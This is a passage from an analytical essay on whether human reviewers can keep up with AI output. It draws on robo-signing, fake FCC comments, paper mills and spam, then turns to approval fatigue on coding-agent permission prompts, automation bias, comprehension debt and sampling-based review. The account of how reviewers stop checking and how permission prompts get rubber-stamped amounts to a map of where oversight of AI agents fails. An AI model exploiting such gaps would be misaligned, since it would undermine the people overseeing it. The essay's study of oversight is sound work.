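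Both sides accept Lemley's reasoning but disagree about the numbers. If few documents ever matter, and it becomes clear which ones do before they cause much harm, it makes sense to save most of the reviewing for those. But a weak patent can cause harm without reaching court if a small firm pays for a licence because it can't afford a lawsuit.

Later review also requires a venue. Since 2012, challengers have been able to contest a granted patent before a board of specialist judges at the patent office instead of going to court. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, a memo by the office's director and general counsel (Squires and Duffy, 2026), reports that in June 2025 the office turned away about 60 percent of these challenges without considering their merits. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports that new challenges fell sharply at the end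 of 2025. By September 2026 the office was turning away only 15 percent, perhaps partly because challengers had stopped bringing cases they expected it to refuse. For a time, the office was pressing examiners to work faster while making their mistakes harder to correct.

### Public comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

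Online forms and automated submission had made comments very cheap to submit. An industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Its contractors hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with prizes, but most of these firms made up the responses and used people's names without permission. The Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel. On the other side of the debate, one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million comments, The Daily Beast reported.

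US agencies must consider public comments when they write rules. Reading 22 million comments at 30 seconds each would take one person about 92 years of full-time work. But the law requires an agency to answer significant arguments, not to count votes, and a million copies of one letter contain the same arguments as a single copy. Software can group identical comments so that staff read each text once. It can also find clumsy variations. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified 1.3 million comments that a program had apparently built from one template by swapping in synonyms.

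The volume of comments therefore made the totals useless as a measure of public opinion, though it was still possible to consider the arguments. Nothing corrected the problem before the FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. The Attorney General's report came out in May 2021. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay about $4.4 million.

### Robo-signing

After the US housing crash, millions of borrowers fell behind on their mortgages. In many states, a lender that wanted to take a house had to give the court an *affidavit*, a sworn statement of what the borrower owed. Courts often relied on the affidavit instead of hearing a witness. Law firms and document companies could prepare these statements in bulk, but somebody who had checked the figures was supposed to sign each one.

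Many signers of foreclosure documents had checked nothing, a practice that became known as *robo-signing*. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined 14 companies that managed mortgages and reported in 2011 that most had too few staff to review the documents properly. The companies each handled from 100 to more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. An employee of one lender, GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would leave less than a minute for each.

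The companies could have fixed this shortage of reviewers fairly cheaply. If it takes 15 minutes to compare an affidavit with the company's records, checking 25,000 a month would take 39 full-time staff. The regulators wrote that the companies had put speed and low cost ahead of accuracy.

Most of the errors the regulators found were small. Where an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the difference was typically less than $500, and it went against the borrower in nearly half the cases. The borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the right to foreclose. But a few foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a new payment plan. The regulators had looked at only about 2,800 files, some chosen because of complaints, so they couldn't estimate how many people had wrongly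 lost their homes.

Regulators ordered the companies to pay independent firms to go back through two years of foreclosures. This second review ran short of reviewers too. American Banker reported that banks complained of a shortage of qualified people and that many companies had lost or destroyed the documents. From January 2013, regulators let 15 companies end the review early in return for about $3.9 billion in cash for borrowers and $6.1 billion in other help. The settlements spread compensation widely without establishing which borrowers had been harmed or how. A later GAO report says that in April 2013 one of the regulators told the banks it supervised to check each foreclosure before completing it.

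### Paper mills and Hindawi

A *paper mill* is a business that produces scientific papers and sells places on the list of authors. Its customers need publications for a degree or a promotion. Templates, invented data and software that rewords existing text made such papers cheap to produce well before ChatGPT.

Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals that Wiley bought in 2021, was especially vulnerable. It published many special issues, each run by guest editors who chose the reviewers. Paper mills got their own people into these roles, so a paper could have a complete set of reviews, none of them independent. Hindawi also charged authors for each paper it accepted, which gave it a reason to let weak work through. The submission fees that some conferences now charge don't create that incentive.

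Outside volunteers noticed many of the fakes. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described "tortured phrases", which appear when software replaces standard terms with synonyms to avoid plagiarism checks. "Artificial intelligence", for instance, becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Searching for one such phrase can turn up suspect papers in hundreds of journals.

Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi's special issues for about three months from October 2022, closed several journals and eventually dropped the Hindawi name. In 2023 the publisher retracted more than 8,000 papers, out of just over 10,000 retractions worldwide by the journal *Nature*'s count. Other researchers had already cited many of them. Retractions have not kept up elsewhere either. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years,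 while the number of retractions doubles every 3.3 years.

### Email spam

Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can make money even if hardly anyone replies. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising a fake pharmacy. The messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would have made the campaign lose a lot of money.

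Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed such a charge in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), with computing time in place of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that depended on the message, the recipient and the date, so that one solution couldn't serve for many emails. The puzzle had to be fairly hard to solve but very easy to check. One of their examples starts with a large prime number *p* and a number *x*, and asks for a *y* such that

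*y*² = *x* (mod *p*)

which means that *y*² and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The recipient's computer checks the answer with one multiplication. Finding it takes roughly as many multiplications as *p* has binary digits, so with a prime of 1,000 digits, sending costs about 1,000 times as much as checking. People could exempt their regular correspondents.

Requiring a computer to solve a puzzle for each email it sent would have artificially restored the high effort of sending a message relative to reading it, but this never became standard. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a charity with a million subscribers would need 116 days on one computer to send a single newsletter. A criminal with a million hijacked computers could still send 8.6 billion messages a day, and the computers' owners would pay for the electricity. In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated the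 effects more carefully, using records from a large internet provider, and concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders.

Filters worked much better. An early kind compared how often each word appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. If a word appears in 5 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of other messages, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 50. Later filters also used the sender's record and users' reports. In 2015 Google said that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05 percent of wanted mail went to the spam folder. People still send enormous amounts of spam, but recipients no longer have to read most of it.

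Some mistakes by a spam filter are tolerable because most do little harm. Users can delete spam that gets through and can usually recover a real message from the spam folder. Each correction also helps improve the filter. A wrongful foreclosure can't be corrected so easily.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What became cheap | Review | What gave way | What restored the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
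| Patents | Refiling | 18 to 20 hours each | Quality and waiting times | Courts, for the few that matter |
| FCC comments | Sending a comment under any name | Little checking of identity | The totals as a measure of opinion | Nothing in time |
| Foreclosures | Preparing affidavits in bulk | Often only a signature | The truth of the oath | Settlements and new rules |
| Hindawi | Fabricating a paper | Reviewers whom mills could supply | Independence of review | Retractions and closures |
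| Email | Sending a message | The recipient's own attention | The usefulness of the inbox | Filters |

In the foreclosure and Hindawi cases, the paperwork of review continued after the review had stopped. A court couldn't tell a careful signature from a careless one, and readers couldn't see who had chosen a paper's reviewers. In both cases, the organisation responsible for checking also gained from moving quickly. Email users, by contrast, suffered from both kinds of filtering error themselves, so they had good reason to choose a service that made few of either.

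The patent system and spam filtering came closest to success, and neither relied on reading everything carefully. A patent that ends up in a lawsuit is usually worth a thousand hours of scrutiny, and the opponent will pay to find its flaws. Spam filters can handle huge numbers of messages because a mistake about any one of them rarely matters.

### Where AI output is different

Much AI output resembles unused patents. A draft that its author throws away needs no review, and a company can leave an analysis unread until someone wants to act on it. But code usually goes into use as soon as a team merges it, and the software company that ordered its developers to double their output still merged 85 percent of pull requests. Unlike a patent, the code has no rival's lawyer searching it for faults before it does harm, so the first warning may be a failure or a break-in.

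Searching for repeated wording also works less well now. The FCC could group identical letters and volunteers could search for tortured phrases, but a language model can write a million comments that share an argument and hardly any wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a US government consultation on health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments it received, and people in a later test could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told the agency and withdrew them.

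A spam filter accepts or rejects a whole message, which is enough when the message is worthless. But an AI-written report may be sound except for one figure on page 12, and a filter would have to either discard the good work or let the error through. The company has also usually asked for the report, so it can't treat the sender as a nuisance.

Computational postage would have little effect for a similar reason. Spam earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message, so a tiny charge could have made it unprofitable. But the 10,000-word report in the earlier example replaces $1,000 of human work, so a charge of a few cents would deter nobody. The postage would have to be $35 to cover the cost of one reading.

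The earlier institutions usually had years to adjust. The patent backlog grew by 45 percent in four years, and the patent office still hasn't reversed most of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing around tenfold a year. Meanwhile, examiners, judges and senior engineers take about as long to train as before.

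## What happens when people approve work they have not read?

The employees who signed thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month must have known they weren't checking them, but most overloaded reviewers gradually stop reading, often without deciding to.

Suppose a programmer reviews 20 changes a week, each takes 30 minutes to read carefully, and nearly all are fine. On a busy day the programmer skims a few, and nothing goes wrong because those changes had no faults. Catching a fault shows at once that reading was worthwhile, but a reviewer who misses one doesn't find out until it causes trouble, perhaps months later and on another team. Each harmless approval makes close reading seem more like a waste of time, so the programmer skims more.

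If one change in 200 has a serious fault, and careful reading would catch half of these, a reviewer who reads nothing lets through on average one avoidable fault in every 400 changes. After 100 unread changes, the reviewer has saved 50 hours, and the chance that no avoidable fault has got through is 0.9975 to the power 100, or 78 percent. The chance of at least one doesn't reach 50 percent until the 277th change, nearly 14 weeks in. If people trace only a quarter of these faults back to the review, the reviewer won't have an even chance of hearing about one for more than a year.

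However, if each fault takes 300 hours to fix, a reviewer who skips the reading for 1,000 changes, about a year's work, saves 500 hours but causes an average of 750 hours of repairs. The reviewer saves time every day, while the repairs come from two or three incidents that other people may have to deal with. The rise in silent approvals at the company that ordered its developers to double their output fits this pattern, although the company's records don't show how closely anyone read the changes.

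### Permission requests from AI agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the user can agree with one click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of these requests. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

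Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the computer never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

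Some of that decline may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner than careful people do. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. And Anthropic published the results to support a product change that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the testers missed six out of seven plainly dangerous commands, and real users are unlikely to be careful enough to catch them all.

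Claude Code users do, however, reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Plans come up less often than commands and describe in ordinary language what the agent is about to do. Users may also reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different one, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure quite the same thing.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before language models. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's wrong advice.

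In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3 percent of those problems. Students followed the aid's wrong advice about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

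Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite this result to argue that people will check AI output more carefully if they expect to have to explain it. That is plausible, but the 1996 result compared people who felt accountable with people who didn't, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Formal responsibility alone can have little effect, as with the people who signed foreclosure affidavits under oath without reading them.

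Someone who reviews a long AI-written report has a harder job than the students did, because the reviewer has to find the sources, while the students had the correct readings in front of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who work with agents also have to do their own task while judging the agent's steps and foreseeing the consequences.

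### Losing the practice that checking requires

Reviewers who pay full attention can still fail if they no longer know how to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skills by using them, and automation takes away most of that practice. They also need more skill than before, because they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Since more reliable machines give operators even less practice, Bainbridge concluded that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training.

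In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the related question of whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, and gave them two short tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

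Programmers with AI scored about 50 percent on average and those without it about 65 percent, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The paper's headline figure is 17 percent. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of the programmers without AI did better than the average programmer with it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 100. Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

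The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer has to do. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think working through these errors is a large part of how the group without AI learned.

From screen recordings, they also sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

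| What the programmer asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Answer questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

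The programmers who scored 86 percent also had the AI write their code, but then worked to understand it. There were only two of them, and nobody assigned people to these groups, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, and its assistant, GPT-4o, is long out of date. One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) fairly objects that it shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. Bainbridge's claim is about losing skills people already have, which would take months or years to test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews similar experiments, in which AI often improves people's work but leaves their later unaided performance the same or worse. It doesn't present them as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

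*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a reviewer's situation, in which 54 computer science students built a simple web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent built better games but understood much less of their own code, with an effect size above 0.80. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand the least.

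All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. They did worse when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

### Comprehension debt

Each approval of unread work adds to what practitioners of code review call "comprehension debt." Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the term to the software trainer Jason Gorman. Duncan (2025) quotes Gorman's definition: "Comprehension debt occurs when teams produce code faster than they can understand it." Most of the discussion is about code, but a company can have the same problem with its contracts or financial models.

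The name comes from *technical debt*, a term programmers have used since the 1990s for shortcuts that make a program harder to change later. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025), the principal of this debt is the work needed to clean up the code, and the interest is the extra effort every change takes until someone cleans it up.

Technical debt is a property of the code, while comprehension debt depends on what people know about the code. If programmers copy the same formula into 20 places, they have technical debt even if they all remember doing it. A tidy, well-tested program has a lot of comprehension debt if nobody has read it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Comprehension Debt* that comprehension debt is harder to notice, because technical debt makes changes slow and awkward, whereas unread code can show no sign of a problem.

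Storey (2026), a software researcher who prefers the term *cognitive debt*, describes a team of students who built a product quickly and by the seventh or eighth week couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This is a single case, but programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported a milder version of the problem. They said they lose track of what their code is supposed to do more often when they work with AI.

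Unread code can accumulate quickly. If ten developers each add 4,000 lines a month that nobody reads, they will have 480,000 unread lines after a year. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 2,400 hours, or 15 months of one person's working time. Some people who build the models also work this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

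The blog post *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (Understanding Data, 2026) replies that a debt you can refinance at no cost isn't really a debt. A model can explain an unfamiliar program in minutes, so nobody has to understand all of it in advance. But the explanation may be wrong, and checking it means reading at least some of the code. A model also can't recover the reason for a decision that nobody wrote down. If the team has time to ask questions when it needs to, the debt is smaller than the 2,400 hours suggest. It is much more serious if the program fails while customers are waiting.

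### How much does an overseer have to understand?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. To meet it, a person must be able to do three things:

- find errors in output that looks plausible
- work out the reasoning behind the output again, under time pressure
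- recognise when the system is outside its limits and someone needs to step in.

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. The person doesn't need to be able to do the whole task by hand. For instance, a programmer can forget a language's exact syntax but has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to test people on this without AI assistance. An examiner could plant a bug in a program and ask the responsible engineer to find it, or give a doctor a patient's chart with an error in it. If people can't pass, the organisation should change how they work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone else. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits apply the same idea to AI laboratories.

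The proposal doesn't put a number on the threshold, which would differ from job to job. Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment. On ordinary days, AI can make up for what a person doesn't know, so the loss of understanding shows only when something unusual happens. That would make a gradual decline look sudden, even without a sharp threshold.

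European law sets a looser standard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, but most AI-written code and reports fall outside the article. The design must enable the overseer, as far as appropriate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
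- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. It does for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, the developer must make oversight possible, and could probably meet that duty even if a customer's staff later approved every output without reading it.

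The customer would have a weaker defence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides effective monitoring into having the right information, noticing what matters in it and interpreting it correctly. A recruiter who has 20 seconds to confirm each rejection may have all the information on screen but no time to notice what matters. This seems to defeat the law's purpose, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, Article 14 doesn't say precisely how much the overseer must understand. The EU's data protection authorities were clearer in their 2018 guidance on a different law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. They wrote that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

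### When it is safe to rely on unread work

People have long relied on things they haven't read. Haldar points out in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that nobody inspects the output of a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Shareholders rarely read a company's accounts line by line, and few patients read the trials behind their medicine.

In these cases, other people have done the checking. An auditor has examined the accounts and can be sued for negligence, and a regulator has reviewed the trials. A compiler has a long record of use. If a million programmers use it once a day and a fault affects one use in 100,000, about ten people will hit the fault every day. Somebody will report it, and one repair will fix it for everyone. Code that an agent wrote this morning for a single team has no such record, and that team will be the first to discover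 its faults. Haldar concedes that agents still make mistakes and usually need supervision, but he thinks people can already treat the code for some kinds of software as they treat a compiler's output.

Reliance is also reasonable when mistakes are easy to see and fix. Threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* gives a first-hand account of often leaving the code for the visible part of an application unread as long as that part looks right and works, but reading the code that could cause an outage. In the example of the 20 weekly changes, reading each change for half an hour prevents one fault per 400 changes, so it saves time overall only if a fault causes more than 200 hours of work. For a prototype in which a fault causes ten hours of work, that half hour of reading saves an average of 90 seconds per change, so the programmer is right to skip it.

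A team with good reasons not to read the work can record that nobody read it, so that no one later mistakes the approval for evidence of a check. The team also needs to know roughly how often the work is wrong. The calculation assumed one serious fault in 200 changes, and a team that reads nothing can't tell if the rate has risen to one in 20.

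## Can a reviewer read a sample instead of the whole?

A team can estimate how often its code changes are faulty with fairly little effort by reading a random sample of them. Catching one particular fault this way is much harder.

### The cost of finding a single error

Suppose a checker accepts a sound document without reading sentence 40. If someone then puts an error in sentence 40 and changes nothing else, the checker reads the same text as before and accepts the document again. A checker that is certain to reject every document with even one error therefore has to read a whole document before accepting it, however it decides where to look next.

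A checker who reads *q* of a document's *n* positions, such as sentences or lines, chosen at random, has a *q*/*n* chance of reading the one with the error. No other way of choosing *q* positions guarantees a higher chance. The chances of reading each position add up to *q*, so at least one position has a chance of *q*/*n* or less, and the error could be there. A 10,000-word report has about 500 sentences. Reading 50 of them at random gives a 10 percent chance of finding a single wrong sentence, and the checker would have to read 475 for a 95 percent chance.

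The chance of catching an error is often lower than the share of the report that the reviewer reads. If a 500-sentence report contains one error, a reviewer who reads 50 sentences and notices only half of the errors they read has a 5 percent chance of catching it. If the error is a contradiction between two sentences, the reviewer has to read both, so reading a random half of the report finds it only about a quarter of the time. But some errors also show up elsewhere, as when a wrong figure in a table no longer matches the total. Mathematicians can encode a proof so that any error shows up throughout the text, but ordinary reports and programs have only a little of this redundancy.

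### How many items to read

Sampling works much better when faults are common. If a fraction *f* of the items are faulty, a randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one fault with probability *p*, the reviewer needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ to equal 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Items to read for a 99% chance |
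|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty item, a reviewer needs to read roughly 3 divided by *f* items. The formula doesn't include the total number of items, so 59 is enough for 2,000 items or 2 million. But it assumes that the supply is much larger than the sample. If a report has 1,000 sections and one is faulty, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 5 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the formula gives 2,995 sections, more than the report contains. The correct number is 950, from the *q*/*n* rule.

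A sample without faults doesn't prove that the rest is sound. If 400 of 10,000 changes are faulty, a random sample of 59 would still contain no faulty changes about one time in 11.

If the team wants to know whether its rate of serious faults has risen from one in 200 to one in 20, it has to read more changes when reviewers miss some of the faults. If careful reading catches half of the serious faults, a true rate of one in 20 looks like one in 40, and the team has to read 119 changes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At half an hour each, this takes about 60 hours. Even if the true rate is only one in 200, the team will find a serious fault in a sample of this size about a quarter of the time, so a single find is a reason to read more changes before deciding that the rate has risen.

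### Testing a billion entries with 177 lookups

Each entry in a table can look acceptable by itself while the table as a whole is wrong. *Property testing*, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies when a few random lookups can reveal such an error. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) traces the field's unofficial beginning to a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1993. According to Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), they wanted to know whether a program computes the function it is supposed to compute.

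The test applies to functions that take a string of bits (0s and 1s) and return a single bit. Such a function is *linear* if, for every pair of strings *x* and *y*,

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*)

The symbol ⊕ means adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A linear function always amounts to choosing certain input bits and reporting whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. With 30 input bits, a table of its values has more than a billion entries. The test has three steps:

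1. Choose two strings *x* and *y* at random.
2. Look up *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*).
3. Accept if the first two values add up to the third, and otherwise reject.

For example, a function of three bits might add the first bit to the third, modulo 2. If *x* is 110 and *y* is 011, then *x* ⊕ *y* is 101. The function's values at these inputs are 1, 1 and 0, and since 1 + 1 = 0, the test accepts.

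A linear function always passes. If making a function linear would mean changing more than a fraction *ε* of the entries in its table, it fails each round with probability greater than *ε*, by a theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012). The sample-size formula therefore applies again. If more than 5 percent of the entries would have to change, the function will fail at least once in 59 rounds at least 95 percent of the time. Those rounds take 177 lookups in a table of a billion entries. Arora, Kelman and Meir note in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) that every tester needs a number of lookups at least proportional to 1/*ε*, so no method could do much better.

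If only one entry is wrong, each of the three lookups has about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it, so the test will almost certainly miss it. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule that a function close to linear fails the test with only a correspondingly small probability.

With a linear function, the user can work around a few wrong entries. To find the correct value for *x*, the user chooses a random *y*, looks up *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*), and adds the two. Each lookup lands on a random entry, so if 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the answer is right at least 98 percent of the time. Repeating this with other values of *y* and taking the majority answer makes a mistake very unlikely. This method doesn't work on a market analysis, because a reader can't reconstruct a wrong sentence from two others chosen at random.

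### What "far from sound" leaves out

*Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) extended the idea to networks and many other objects. A tester in this framework must usually accept an object that has the required property and usually reject one that is far from having it. It may accept or reject anything in between.

Suppose a company wants to divide 1,000 employees into two shifts, and some pairs can't work together. There are 499,500 pairs. To get an exact answer, any procedure that doesn't use chance may have to check a number of pairs that grows with the square of the number of employees. A tester can instead pick a small random group, check every pair in it for conflicts, and try to split that group into two shifts. The required group size depends on *ε* but not on the size of the workforce. If the group can't be split,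 neither can the whole workforce, so the group is proof of the problem, and the tester never rejects a workforce that can be split. Goldreich and colleagues point out that for some other properties of networks, a tester would have to check a large share of all the pairs.

One argument for ignoring the cases in between uses the example of a design that people can change later. The tester always accepts a good design and usually rejects one that would take many changes to fix. It may accept a bad design that needs only a few changes, but people can still make those changes.

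This reasoning works if the harm a fault does depends on the number of changes needed to fix it, which is often untrue of reports and programs. The tester would rate a drug leaflet with one misplaced decimal point as almost perfect, because the error takes one keystroke to correct. But a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone finds the error.

A tester can still save time as a first check. Goldreich and colleagues note that the saving is greatest when most objects are either good or very bad. In the earlier report with 100 factual claims, checking ten at random takes 50 minutes. If the model made up 30 of the claims, the reviewer has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one and can then send the report back, saving seven and a half hours. If only one claim is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10 percent, so a report that passes may still need a full check.

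### Factories and company accounts

Engineers developed *acceptance sampling* in the 1920s, and it became common in industry during the Second World War. A buyer tests a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the number of defects stays within a set limit. When the test destroys the product, as with a fuse, the buyer has to sample. The table compares two rules for a delivery of 10,000 components.

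| Defective components in the delivery | Chance of acceptance if 59 are tested and none may fail | Chance of acceptance if 93 are tested and one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 94% | more than 99% |
| One component | 99.4% | 100% |

Both rules stop nearly all deliveries with 5 percent defects. The larger sample is fairer to good suppliers, because a single defect found by chance doesn't lead to rejection. Neither rule protects a buyer who can't tolerate even one defective component.

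Sampling suits factories because a badly adjusted machine usually spoils many parts, and one bad bolt does about as much harm as another. Some AI errors also repeat. An agent that confuses American and European date formats while converting 10,000 records will probably get thousands of them wrong, and a sample of 59 will almost certainly catch the error. A sample is much less likely to find a mistake in a single record, even if that record determines whether a customer gets a loan.

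Auditors of listed US companies use a more elaborate method, under rules set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much compared with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor examines every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. The auditor compares this estimate with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements misleading.

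For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the standard treats an estimated misstatement of $10,000 as reasonably safe. An estimate close to $50,000 would not be, because the true figure could easily exceed the limit.

This method works only when errors add up. Ten overstatements of $300 matter about as much as one of $3,000. But ten spelling mistakes in a program's comments don't add up to a security flaw, so a reviewer can't usefully estimate how dangerous the program is by multiplying the faults in a sample by 20.

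The standard also warns that an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the entries that are there. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check that each shipment appears in the accounts. Reviewers of AI-written code have the same problem when a program lacks an input check. The missing check won't appear in any sample of the code, so the reviewer has to start from a list of what the program should do.

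A reviewer who reads everything can still miss errors. The PCAOB distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that an auditor examines an error and doesn't recognise it. A larger sample reduces only the first risk.

### Reading the most important parts in full

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one large enough that a misstatement in it alone could exceed the tolerable amount. They may then divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group.

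Suppose a team has 1,000 code changes and time to read 100. Fifty of them affect payments. A fault in a payment change causes 1,000 hours of work, and a fault in any other change causes 10. In both groups, one change in 100 is faulty. If reading a change always reveals its fault, reading a simple random sample of 100 prevents about 60 hours of work on average. Reading all 50 payment changes and a random 50 of the others prevents about 505 hours on average.

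This depends on knowing in advance which changes matter. An auditor can see an invoice's recorded value before opening the file, but a small change to how a program handles dates can break payments even if nothing in its code refers to them. If the people or agents who write the changes also label them, they may label too many as harmless. Reading the 50 random changes from the other group also tests whether the labels are right. The team should calculate fault rates separately for the two groups, because the changes it read, taken together, are no longer typical of the whole.

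### When rare checks can deter

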